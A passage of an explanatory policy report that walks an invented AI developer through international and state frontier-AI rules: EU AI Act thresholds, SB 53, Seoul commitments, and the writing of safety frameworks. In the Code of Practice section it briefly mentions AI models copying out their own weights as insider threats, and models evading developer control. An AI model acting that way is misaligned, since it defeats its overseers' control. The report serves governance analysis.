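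Reporting should take the invented developer relatively little work, because much of the material overlaps with what EU law requires. The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French AI safety organisation, compared the questionnaire with the AI Act and the EU's Code of Practice. According to the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, 80 per cent of the questions refer to requirements that the EU rules cover, and 58 per cent of those, or about 46 per cent of the whole questionnaire, align strongly or partly with the rules. A company that already prepares this evidence for the AI Office can reuse some of it in its Hiroshima report, which has the advantage of being public.

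### The promises made in Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments come closer than the Hiroshima code to a rule about when to stop developing or deploying a model. The British and South Korean governments obtained them from 16 companies at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Each company promised to assess the risks of its frontier models throughout their lifecycle and to publish a safety framework. According to the law firm Freshfields, the framework would set out the thresholds at which the company would consider a risk "intolerable" unless reduced. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. It was to publish the thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

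Suppose the invented developer had signed and had set a threshold that a model must not give someone with basic training in biology substantial help in making a known pathogen. Tests suggest that the new model does give such help. The company adds filters that block these requests, then has testers try to get round them. It can release the model if the filters work, but it has promised not to if they keep failing. The promise covers development as well as deployment, so it could also apply during the three months when only the company's own staff used the model.

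The weakness in this example is that the company controls every step, from choosing the threshold to deciding whether the filters are good enough. A competitor with a much higher threshold could release a more dangerous model and still keep its own promise.

Some large developers that are not on the OECD's list of reports signed the voluntary safety commitments in Seoul. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* names Meta, xAI and Mistral AI among the signatories, along with Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI. According to the UK government, companies from China and the United Arab Emirates also signed, including the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by February 2025.

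Many companies published their frameworks, though some were late. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, counted at least 12 companies with a safety framework in November 2025, more than twice as many as at the start of the year. This implies that only about five had one in January, a few weeks before the deadline. Even if all 12 were among the 16 original signatories, four signatories would have had no framework nine months after the deadline. The Seoul deadline probably accounts for some of the increase, but companies may also have been preparing for the EU's Code of Practice, which the EU was drafting over the same period. The count also doesn't measure the frameworks' quality, which varies a good deal.

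Some evidence suggests that thresholds affect what companies do. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each added stronger safeguards to new models because their internal tests could not rule out that the models would help someone build a biological weapon. This is roughly how the Seoul commitments are supposed to work. It is weaker evidence that companies would keep their promise to hold a model back, because they released these models, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note. Holding a model back would also cost a company far more than adding a filter.

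The commitments name no one to verify that companies keep them, and they set no penalty for breaking them. A company would lose only some goodwill if it openly dropped its thresholds, though lying to customers about its safety measures may break consumer protection law.

### How well companies kept an earlier set of promises

The best test of such promises covers an older set, the voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from seven leading AI companies in July 2023. Nine more companies joined later. The companies agreed, among other things, to test models before release, protect model weights and report publicly on what the models can do. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies against a detailed scheme based on the eight commitments. They gave credit only for what a company had disclosed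 publicly.

OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, while the average was a little over 50 per cent. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where they averaged 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. Companies have good reasons not to publish the details of their security, and this method cannot distinguish undisclosed protection from a lack of protection. The original commitments were also loosely worded, so the researchers had to decide what would count as keeping them. But if a company makes a public promise and discloses nothing about it afterwards, the public cannot tell whether it kept the promise either. Wang, Huang and colleagues therefore recommend that companies disclose how they meet each commitment, in a form that others can verify.

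### Due diligence and complaints to a contact point

The OECD's due diligence guidance for AI connects the technology to the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, an older system that has a complaints procedure. The Guidelines are recommendations from governments to companies on matters such as human rights, labour and the environment. Due diligence means that a company looks for harms connected with its business and deals with them. The OECD released the AI guidance at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. AusNCP's *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, a page from Australia's contact point for the Guidelines, describes it as the most comprehensive guidance on AI risk management available, though the contact point's job includes promoting such guidance. The OECD also planned an online tool to help businesses compare the guidance with national frameworks.

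The OECD's general method for due diligence has six steps. The invented developer would first adopt a policy and make particular managers responsible for it. It would then look for actual and possible harms, including those caused by its suppliers and customers, such as poor treatment of the workers who label its training data. Next it would act to prevent or reduce those harms, track whether its measures worked, and report what it had done. The last step is remedy, which means helping to put right any harm the company has caused or contributed to. Neither the Hiroshima code nor the Seoul commitments includes remedy for the people a company has harmed.

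The guidance is voluntary and sets no deadlines for these steps. But every government that adheres to the Guidelines must set up a National Contact Point, an office that promotes them and hears complaints about companies. The United States, South Korea and most EU countries have one. A trade union, a campaign group or an affected person can complain that a company has not observed the Guidelines. The contact point first decides whether the complaint merits further examination. If it does, the office offers mediation and publishes a statement at the end, usually with recommendations. Some contact points also state whether the company observed the Guidelines.

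The company can refuse to take part, and the contact point cannot fine it or order it to pay compensation. A critical statement can still harm the company, because investors and customers read such statements and government agencies that support exports are supposed to consider them when deciding whether to back a company.

An older case about software suggests what to expect. Privacy International and other groups complained to the British contact point that Gamma International had supplied surveillance software that Bahrain used against activists. In a statement published in February 2015, the contact point found that the company lacked the human rights policy and due diligence that the Guidelines call for, but it did not establish that the company had supplied Bahrain. It recommended changes but had no power to make the company adopt them.

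The procedure also commonly takes a year or more, by which time the invented developer would probably have replaced the model. A complaint is therefore more likely to affect how a company prepares its next release.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September, when the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom were among the first to sign. Signing the treaty does not oblige a state to carry it out. The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it.

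States that join the convention must adopt or maintain measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Where appropriate, these measures must require testing before a system's first use and again after significant changes. States must also ensure that people can seek a remedy when an AI system violates their human rights, and must consider whether some uses call for a ban or a moratorium. States choose their own laws and regulators, so a state could meet the testing requirement with either a strict licensing system or a much lighter duty on companies to test their own products.

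The convention requires each state to apply its rules to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other private companies, the state must formally declare whether it will apply the same rules or address the risks by "other appropriate measures" that fit the convention's purpose. This was a compromise between negotiators who wanted equal treatment and those, including the United States, who did not want to bind private companies. If the invented developer sold its model to a ministry that used it to decide benefit claims, the convention would cover the ministry's use. The rules for ordinary sales to businesses would depend on the option each state had chosen.

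States need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence. Research and development on systems that are not yet available for use is also exempt, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The developer's early experiments would normally be exempt, but its three months of internal use are harder to classify because its staff were already using the model for real work.

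A conference of the member states oversees the convention, and each state must report to it within two years of joining. No international inspector visits companies, and states settle disputes about the convention by negotiation or other peaceful means. The convention creates no regulator and does not require developers to file any forms. In the EU, it affects developers in practice through the AI Act, which already binds them and which the EU regards as its main means of carrying out the convention.

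### A proposal for an international checker

Canada has proposed an international body for AI called a Technology Stability Board. In November 2026, the civil society organisations CeSIA, The Future Society and Pour Demain urged EU leaders to support it in an open letter, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), they argue that even the EU's most demanding duties rely on what developers report about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, for example about the computation a company has used or the results of its evaluations.

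The proposed name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up in 2009 after the financial crisis. That board co-ordinates financial regulators and reviews how its members apply agreed standards, but its decisions are not legally binding and it doesn't supervise individual banks. An AI board with the same powers could compare how well governments check their developers. It would need access to the invented company's records and models, which the financial board's powers would not give it, to find out whether the company's own test results were accurate.

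## Deciding whether a model is covered

Unlike a voluntary code, which covers any company that joins it, a statute covers only those that fit its definitions. The invented developer's first practical step is therefore to compare its model and its accounts with the definitions in each place where it wants to sell. Whether it is covered depends mostly on the computation spent on training (6×10^25 operations, or 2×10^26 in the variant) and its annual revenue (2 billion euros).

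### The European Union

The AI Act has two levels for general-purpose models. The lower level covers any model that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a model normally qualifies for the lower level if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

The upper level is for models with systemic risk, and the legal test is about ability. Under Article 51, a model belongs there if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Because that is hard to establish, the Act presumes it for any model whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total. (Floating-point operations are arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part, the usual kind in training.)

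A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or of learning that it will. The company training the invented model would know the planned total before it started, so the two weeks would probably begin before training did, even though the model would not pass 10^25 operations until about 15 days into the 87-day run. In its notification, the company can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite the amount of computation, but the Commission can reject the argument.

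The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises it. An annex to the Act lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. Another criterion is the model's impact on the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. From six months after the designation, the developer can ask the Commission to reconsider it. The Commission can also change the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the Parliament or the Council can block.

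### California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets a two-stage test. The first stage covers foundation models trained using more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The second stage identifies large frontier developers, who bear most of the heavier duties, as those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

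The revenue figure includes the revenue of affiliates, which are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share an owner with it. A small laboratory owned by a large group therefore counts as large, but one that has raised billions from minority investors and sold almost nothing does not.

If the hypothetical developer started training a successor model planned to use 2×10^26 operations, the statute would cover the developer from that day. Its existing model would still not need a transparency report.

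California has no equivalent of the Commission's power to designate a single model. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers it covered. Legislators removed that power to meet opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), and raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million. The California Department of Technology now reviews the definitions every year and must make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027, but only the Legislature can adopt them.

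New York and Illinois use the same two figures, though New York adopted them late. The bill that went to Governor Hochul in 2025 defined large developers as those that had spent more than $100 million on computation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Unlike a revenue test, a spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory with no sales.

### South Korea

South Korea's safety duties apply only to systems whose training took at least 10^26 operations in total, a threshold set by the decree that accompanies the AI Basic Act. The system must also use the most advanced technology and pose risks that could broadly and seriously affect people's lives, physical safety or basic rights. A developer just above the threshold can therefore dispute whether its model is covered, which is much harder in California.

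The decree has a separate test for foreign companies. A company with no office in Korea must appoint a local representative if its revenue in the previous year reached 1 trillion won, if its AI services earned 10 billion won, or if it averaged a million Korean users a day over three months. The invented developer's revenue of two billion euros is well over 1 trillion won, so it would need a representative in either variant unless it opened an office in Korea.

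### Modified and open models

The EU and California both count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward a model's total training compute. The original hypothetical model has used 6×10^25 operations so far, so another 4×10^25 would bring it to California's limit of 10^26. A long programme of reinforcement learning could use that much, so the company has to keep a running count.

The AI Act and California's law count computation differently. A recital of the AI Act also includes the computation used to generate synthetic data, which is training text written by another model. California's definition also covers "other material modifications" but doesn't mention synthetic data. A model trained largely on a larger model's output could therefore have a noticeably higher total under the AI Act than under California's law.

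When a company modifies another company's general-purpose model, it isn't obvious whose model the result is. Under the Commission's guidelines, the company becomes the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For the invented model, that third is 2×10^25 operations. A bank that fine-tunes it on a few million customer letters would use a tiny fraction of that and would stay a customer.

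Suppose instead that the developer publishes the weights of its 6×10^25 model, and a second company spends a further 5×10^25 operations on improving it. Under the EU guidelines, the second company has passed the one-third mark and has a systemic-risk model of its own. California's position is less clear. The combined total is 1.1×10^26, so the result appears to be a frontier model. But a frontier developer is someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computation to meet the threshold, and neither company has done so alone. On a literal reading, no frontier developer would be responsible for the frontier model. The text leaves some room for the Attorney General to argue that the first company's computation counts toward the second company's total.

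California's law and the EU AI Act both still apply to the original developer when a model's weights are published. California's definition of deployment includes making a model available for copying or modification. The AI Act exempts free and open-source models from some paperwork, but not if they carry systemic risk.

### The invented case

The table shows how these tests apply to both versions of the model, assuming the company has trained nothing larger and has no office in South Korea.

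| Law | Test | 6×10^25 operations | 2×10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10^25 operations, or designation | Presumed to apply | Presumed to apply |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26; over $500 million in revenue for a large developer | Not covered | Covered, as a large frontier developer |
| South Korea, safety duties | At least 10^26, advanced technology and serious risk | Not covered | Covered if the other two conditions hold |
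| South Korea, local representative | 1 trillion won in revenue, or one of two other tests | Required | Required |
| New York and Illinois, from 1 January 2027 | As in California | Not covered | Covered if the company operates there |

The EU's heaviest duties for general-purpose models therefore apply to the smaller model, but none of California's do. Several duties depend on release, so they may not apply while only the company's own staff use the model.

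### Computation as a stand-in for danger

Training computation is a rough guide to what a model can do, and it is becoming less reliable. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. By his account, better algorithms have contributed more than extra computation to recent growth in ability.

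Reinforcement learning counts toward California's threshold of 10^26, so if Anthropic had left it out of its figure, the models might still have exceeded the threshold. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) notes that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish has since clarified that the figure does include it. Anthropic's figure is therefore close enough to California's measure to compare the two, apart from any uncertainty over synthetic data. Most of the year's Claude models, including some of the most capable anywhere when they came out, were probably not frontier models under California law.

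Anthropic could still be a frontier developer, since one model above the threshold is enough. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks that Anthropic's top Mythos and Fable models probably used more than 10^26 operations and that several of its Opus models used less. If that is right, California would require a transparency report for those Mythos and Fable models but not for those Opus models. This gap may matter little for Anthropic, because it publishes long safety reports with its models anyway. But a less careful developer with equally good methods could release a model as strong as the smaller Claude models without having to publish a report on it in California. The same gap will exist in New York and Illinois once their laws apply, and it also exists in South Korea.

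The EU's threshold is a tenth of California's, so a model trained with half of California's limit is still five times over the EU's. Kaplan's statement gives no lower bound, and some of the models may have used much less compute, but the Commission could still designate those models if it judged them capable enough. The AI Act is the only law compared here that already has a way to cover a very efficient model.

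The gap will probably widen, as Nesov illustrates with a calculation based on guessed inputs. If one of Anthropic's strongest models took 3×10^26 operations to train, and methods have since become about three times as efficient, a new model of the same ability would take about 10^26. California's law covers only models above 10^26, so a developer could use exactly that many operations and not be covered. One more improvement in efficiency would put a model of the same ability well below the threshold.

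Training computation also doesn't include improvements made after training. A company can make a system more capable by letting the finished model reason for longer before it answers, connecting it to better tools or running thousands of copies together.

Lowering California's threshold to 10^25 operations would cover the efficient models again, but also older, weaker models whose developers used compute inefficiently. This would be an odd result, because the legislature stated in its findings that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

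### Why legislators still count operations

A threshold can be useful even if it doesn't measure danger accurately, because a developer knows the number in advance. A capability test gives a result only after the developer has spent the money, and that result may be wrong if the testers fail to bring out what the model can do. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the expert report that the Legislature drew on for its law. They call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and want governments to be able to replace the metric as well as the number. They also point to the lack of a rigorous science of AI evaluation, which is a reason not to rely on capability tests alone.

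The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* also credits the computation and revenue tests with giving the law a clear and narrow scope, though it says the definition of a frontier model could be better. A small company can quickly tell that it isn't covered, which is useful even if the thresholds are set at the wrong level.

The evidence is weaker for another claimed advantage of computation, that outsiders can check it. The Legislature told the California Department of Technology to prefer definitions that people other than the developer can verify. Kaplan says that public estimates of the computation behind Claude models have typically been too high. Nesov had put Anthropic's Opus 4 series at about 3×10^26 operations and now thinks the true figure may be a quarter of that. An official who relied on the earlier estimate would have classed those models as frontier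 models when they were probably below the threshold. The department stopped taking public comments on 1 June 2026, six months before Anthropic published its figures, but it can still consider those figures in its first recommendations.

### Other ways to draw the line

The best-developed alternative is to assess what a model can do. EU law already does this in principle, but uses computation as a shortcut. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a limit between the two, based on pretraining loss. This measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so a lower loss means a better model, regardless of how much computation went into it. Each laboratory would commit not to pass a given limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. An efficient model could not avoid this limit, as it can avoid one based on the number of operations.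 But, as Kaplan points out, pretraining loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows, and much of a model's skill at programming and science comes from that stage. Kaplan supports shared measures but argues that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

Other proposals would regulate the company rather than the individual model. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), a proposed California ballot measure would create a commission to oversee "frontier AI companies", defined by their scale and by substantial AI research in the state. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want AI companies to disclose how they divide all their computation between research, customers and safety work, with an independent auditor to verify the figures. Their main aim is to slow AI development, but the same disclosures would help a regulator see which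 companies are working at the frontier. A company could not avoid a company-wide rule by keeping each model just under a limit, but the rule would still miss a small firm that obtained a powerful model from somebody else.

California has not settled which companies its rules should cover. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, lists this among the design choices the state has to make. The governor's office has since proposed much wider coverage. Its recommendations, announced in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), include baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing during training, development and deployment. They would also let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. That power would depend on what a developer does with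 a model rather than on how much computation went into it. None of this is law yet, but if the Legislature adopted the baseline standards as proposed, they would cover the invented developer's smaller model in California too.

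## Writing the risk-management plan

The EU's Code of Practice and the laws of California, New York and Illinois call for a written safety framework and specify what it must contain. South Korea requires developers to manage risks and report the results to the government. The OECD's clause on systematic risk management doesn't call for a document.

### The steps in the EU Code

Article 55 of the AI Act sets out the main duties for models with systemic risk in less than a page. Developers must test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) expands these duties into ten commitments. In a statement included in the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the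 drafting say they assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to meet them. The chapter covers the invented developer in both versions of the case.

A company that signs must have an approved framework within four weeks after notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. If the invented developer notifies the Commission on the day its 87-day training run begins, the framework is due with 59 days of training left, about five months before the first sale. The company therefore has to choose its limits before it knows what the model can do, which makes it harder to fit the limits to the results. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving the framework.

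The company can start from a sample framework published by METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The sample is drawn mainly from the Code and has example wording and empty sections to fill in. Anyone may copy it, though METR warns that it may not fully meet the Code.

The first task is to identify the risks. Every signatory must cover four:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
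- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

The developer must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Such a risk is systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, would significantly affect the EU market and could spread at scale. If the hypothetical developer expects dozens of banks to use its model for loan decisions, it should consider whether one hidden flaw could make them all reject the same applicants. For each risk it identifies, the developer writes scenarios of how the harm could happen.

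Next the developer analyses how likely and how severe each harm is. It collects background information such as incident records and forecasts, tests the model, and traces the steps that lead from the model to the harm, which is called risk modelling. Risk modelling can produce a numerical estimate. Suppose 200 people a year would seriously try to use the invented model to make a pathogen. Filters stop 95 per cent of them, which leaves 10, and the model's help raises each one's chance of success by one in a thousand. That gives an expected 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 additional attacks a year, or one a century. If the filters stop only 80 per cent, the figure is four times as high. Nobody knows inputs like these with much confidence, and the Code also accepts a verbal estimate such as "moderate".

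The developer then compares its findings with the limits already set in its framework. For the four compulsory risks, these limits are tiers that must be measurable and based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be beyond the model's present abilities. In biology, a developer might define one tier as answering exam questions as well as a graduate and the next as guiding a novice through laboratory work. It must describe the safeguards each tier would require and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached. It must also leave a safety margin, since tests can miss abilities and safeguards can fail. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must not go ahead with developing, selling or using the model until it has reduced the risk.

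The Code lets each company choose its own acceptable level of risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points this out but argues that fixing the level beforehand stops a company from adjusting it when a release is near. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* makes much the same argument. Fixing the level does give some protection, but less than this argument implies, because the Code also lets a signatory update its framework. A company whose new model had just passed a limit could raise the limit. It couldn't do so secretly, because it would have to record how and why it made the change, justify the new level, and send the updated framework to the AI Office within five business days.

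Mitigations come in two kinds. Safety mitigations reduce the harm that people can do with the model or that the model can do on its own. Examples include removing dangerous material from the training data, filtering requests and answers, training the model to refuse, and giving vetted customers access first. These mitigations must work even when people try to get around them.

Security mitigations protect the weights from theft. At a minimum, the Code requires a company to plan for attackers that include an outside group comparable to ten experienced professionals, working for several months with up to 1 million euros and no existing access to the company. They also include insiders, among them the company's own AI models, which might copy their weights out. A model is exempt from the security commitment if the public can already download a more capable one.

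The company also has to assign responsibility for each part of this work. It can follow a structure that the Code presumes to be adequate. A board committee oversees risk management, and the executives who run research and products manage the risks their work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors those risks and must not also run research or products. Internal auditors tell the board whether the arrangements work. The company must give all these people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

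The last step is review, which continues for as long as the model is on the market. At least every 12 months after release, the developer must check whether the framework is still adequate and whether the company has followed it, and must record any departures and the reasons for them. A serious incident or a major change in the model's abilities can trigger an earlier review. The drafters also wanted the Commission to review the Code itself, for instance every two years.

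### What signing changes

A company that signs the Code can use it to show that it meets its duties under the AI Act. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines say the AI Office will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, which gives the invented developer a fairly clear idea of what officials will ask for. But the Code's objectives state that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance", so a company could in principle carry out every measure and still break the Act.

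A company that doesn't sign the Code still has to meet the same duties, and the guidelines suggest that it compare its own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps. It can also expect more requests for information. It would therefore probably write a similar document and also have to defend each difference. Not signing is most useful to a company that has a better method than the Code's or objects to particular measures.

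Companies can also sign part of the Code, which the European Commission publishes as three separate chapters. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign at all.

Models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The invented developer's model is too new to qualify for that deadline.

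### Ten subjects in three state laws

The state laws apply only in the variant of the case. In the text of California's act that AGORA reproduces, a large frontier developer's safety framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects:

1. using national and international standards and industry best practice
2. setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk
3. applying mitigations
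4. reviewing the assessments and mitigations before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company
5. using third parties to assess risks and mitigations
6. updating the framework
7. securing unreleased weights
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. governing all this internally
10. managing catastrophic risk from internal use

The word "approaches" is broad. On a literal reading, a developer that never used outside assessors might satisfy the fifth item by explaining why it considered its own staff sufficient.

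New York's list has the same ten subjects, but the text on the New York State Senate site requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. The Illinois General Assembly kept California's wording. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and a de facto national standard, while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork" of state laws. The first description is more accurate about what a framework must contain, and the invented developer could publish one document for all three states if it wrote to New York's standard. The second fits other duties better, such as Illinois's yearly audit.

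The states cover a narrower set of risks than the EU does, so a framework written only for California's law would leave out risks that the EU covers. In state law, catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a model evading the control of its developer or user, and cyberattacks or certain serious crimes that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. It does not include large-scale manipulation of voters. It also seems to exclude cyberattacks in which a human hacker directs the model throughout, which the EU's Code plainly covers.

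In South Korea, Article 32 of the AI Basic Act requires the developer of a covered high-performance system to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's lifecycle. The developer must also set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results of these measures to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The Act doesn't require the developer to publish a framework, and it leaves the detailed methods to the ministry.

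| Subject | EU Code of Practice | California, New York and Illinois | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | Four compulsory risks, plus others the developer finds | Catastrophic risk | Risks throughout the lifecycle |
| Limits | Measurable tiers that the developer chooses | Thresholds that the developer chooses | None in the Act |
| Mitigations | Safeguards for each tier, able to withstand attack | Description of the developer's approach; in New York, in detail | Duty to reduce the risks found |
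| Security of weights | Minimum list of attackers to plan for | Description of practices for unreleased weights | Nothing specific in the Act |
| Responsibility | Oversight, management, monitoring and assurance | Description of internal governance | System for monitoring and responding to incidents |
| Review | At least every 12 months after release | At least yearly; reasons for material changes within 30 days | No interval in the Act |
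| Who sees the plan | AI Office in full; public summary where necessary | Public, with redactions | Ministry receives the results |

### Where NIST and ISO standards fit

The first item on the state lists concerns documents that many companies already use, such as the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and divides the work into four functions. "Govern" sets up responsibilities and policies, "map" identifies the context and the risks, "measure" assesses the risks, and "manage" decides what to do about them. These functions overlap heavily with the steps in the EU Code, so a company that has followed NIST's framework will already have much of the material it needs to write its own.

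The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish two relevant standards. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risks. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and reviews through which a company controls its AI work. An outside body can certify that a company meets these requirements. The certificate is evidence of an orderly process, but it doesn't show that a particular model is safe, because the standard doesn't limit how much a model may help someone build a weapon.

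None of these standards replaces a framework under the laws described here, though signatories of the EU Code may be able to rely on international standards where these overlap with the Code. A European harmonised standard would have more force, because under the AI Act a developer that complied with one would be presumed to meet the duties it covered.

### Following a plan with self-chosen limits

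The main weakness of these laws is that a developer must follow its plan but largely decides what the plan demands. Suppose the invented developer, in the variant of the case, publishes this clause:

> We will take appropriate steps before releasing a model that could pose severe biological risks.

An official from the California Attorney General's office asks for evidence that the company complied. The company produces the minutes of a meeting at which managers discussed biological risks and decided that the existing filters were good enough. That would probably satisfy the clause, because a discussion can be an appropriate step and the company never defined "severe". The official could show a breach only if the company had done nothing at all, or had misled the public about what it did. Now suppose the clause reads:

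> We will not release a model if its filters let through more than 50 of 5,000 dangerous biology requests written by an outside team. The chief risk officer must sign the test result before release.

The official now needs only the test result, the signature and the release date. If the filters let through 65 requests and the company released the model anyway, it broke its own framework, even if nobody misused the model and the managers thought the risk was small.

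The company that wrote the second clause risks a penalty it would have avoided with the first, which gives every developer a reason to write vaguely. A clause can also be easy to check but far too lenient. With a limit of 2,500 requests, the official would have found the company in full compliance.

The EU Code partly addresses this problem. It requires measurable tiers and a justification of why they keep the risk acceptable, so an examiner at the AI Office could object to the vague clause. New York's requirement to describe things "in detail" may support a similar objection. In Illinois, the auditor will report on whether the developer has "substantially complied", but the act doesn't require the auditor to decide whether the developer's limits are strict enough.

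### How the published frameworks score

Most published frameworks are closer to the vague clause. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the 12 that AI companies had published after the Seoul summit, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gave reasons and quotations for all 780 scores. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent.

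The most common gaps were in basic parts of a plan. Most companies scored near zero on committing to look for unknown risks, as opposed to familiar ones such as biological weapons. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds used words like "severe" without a measurable definition. Plans for dealing with loss of control mostly described future research. Companies also tended to write that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, often without making clear who would make the final decision. Several measured their risks against those of competitors, which could lower standards across the industry.

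The benchmark behind these low scores comes from an earlier proposal led by Siméon Campos, also one of the paper's authors, and it holds a young industry to the standards of much older ones. The paper acknowledges that low scores may be natural at this stage. The scores also measure what companies wrote, so a company could score badly because it documented good habits thinly, or score well with a good document that it ignored. Comparing the companies with one another is more informative because it doesn't depend on the standards of industries such as nuclear power. A company that adopted the best practices found among the 12 would score 54 per cent, three times the median.

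The study also covers only companies that had a framework to grade. A comparison by the Future of Life Institute (November 2025) lists frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai. Z.ai had promised one in Seoul, when it was called Zhipu.

Since the study appeared in December 2025, California's law has taken effect and the Commission has gained the power to enforce the EU duties. Stelling and colleagues criticized some companies for weakening their commitments without a clear justification. In California, a large frontier developer must now publish its reasons within 30 days of a material change to its framework, and New York's act will require the same. Companies may also have replaced the frameworks the study graded. But none of the new laws sets a numerical limit on risk, and when the study came out, it was still legally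 unclear what counts as a developer breaking its own framework in California.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, also points out the lack of quantitative risk limits. In aviation, for example, regulators expect the failure of an aircraft system to cause a catastrophe no more than about once in a billion flight hours. A comparable limit for the invented developer might be one additional biological attack in a thousand years. The developer estimated one in a hundred years, so it would have to improve the filters or keep the model off the market.

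### The case for flexible plans

Aircraft engineers have decades of failure data, whereas the hypothetical developer guessed every number in its calculation. This lack of data is the main reason to let companies set and revise their own limits. If a legislature wrote today's best guess into law, developers could spend their effort passing an outdated test.

In the expert report behind California's law, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues argue that policy should first produce better evidence, and that transparency is one way to do this. Once frameworks are public, researchers can compare them, customers can ask hard questions, and legislators can see which practices work before making them compulsory. The Legislature adopted this reasoning in its findings, which refer to policies that "leverage industry expertise, and recognize leading safety practices". The study by Stelling and colleagues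 is an example of the scrutiny that publication makes possible.

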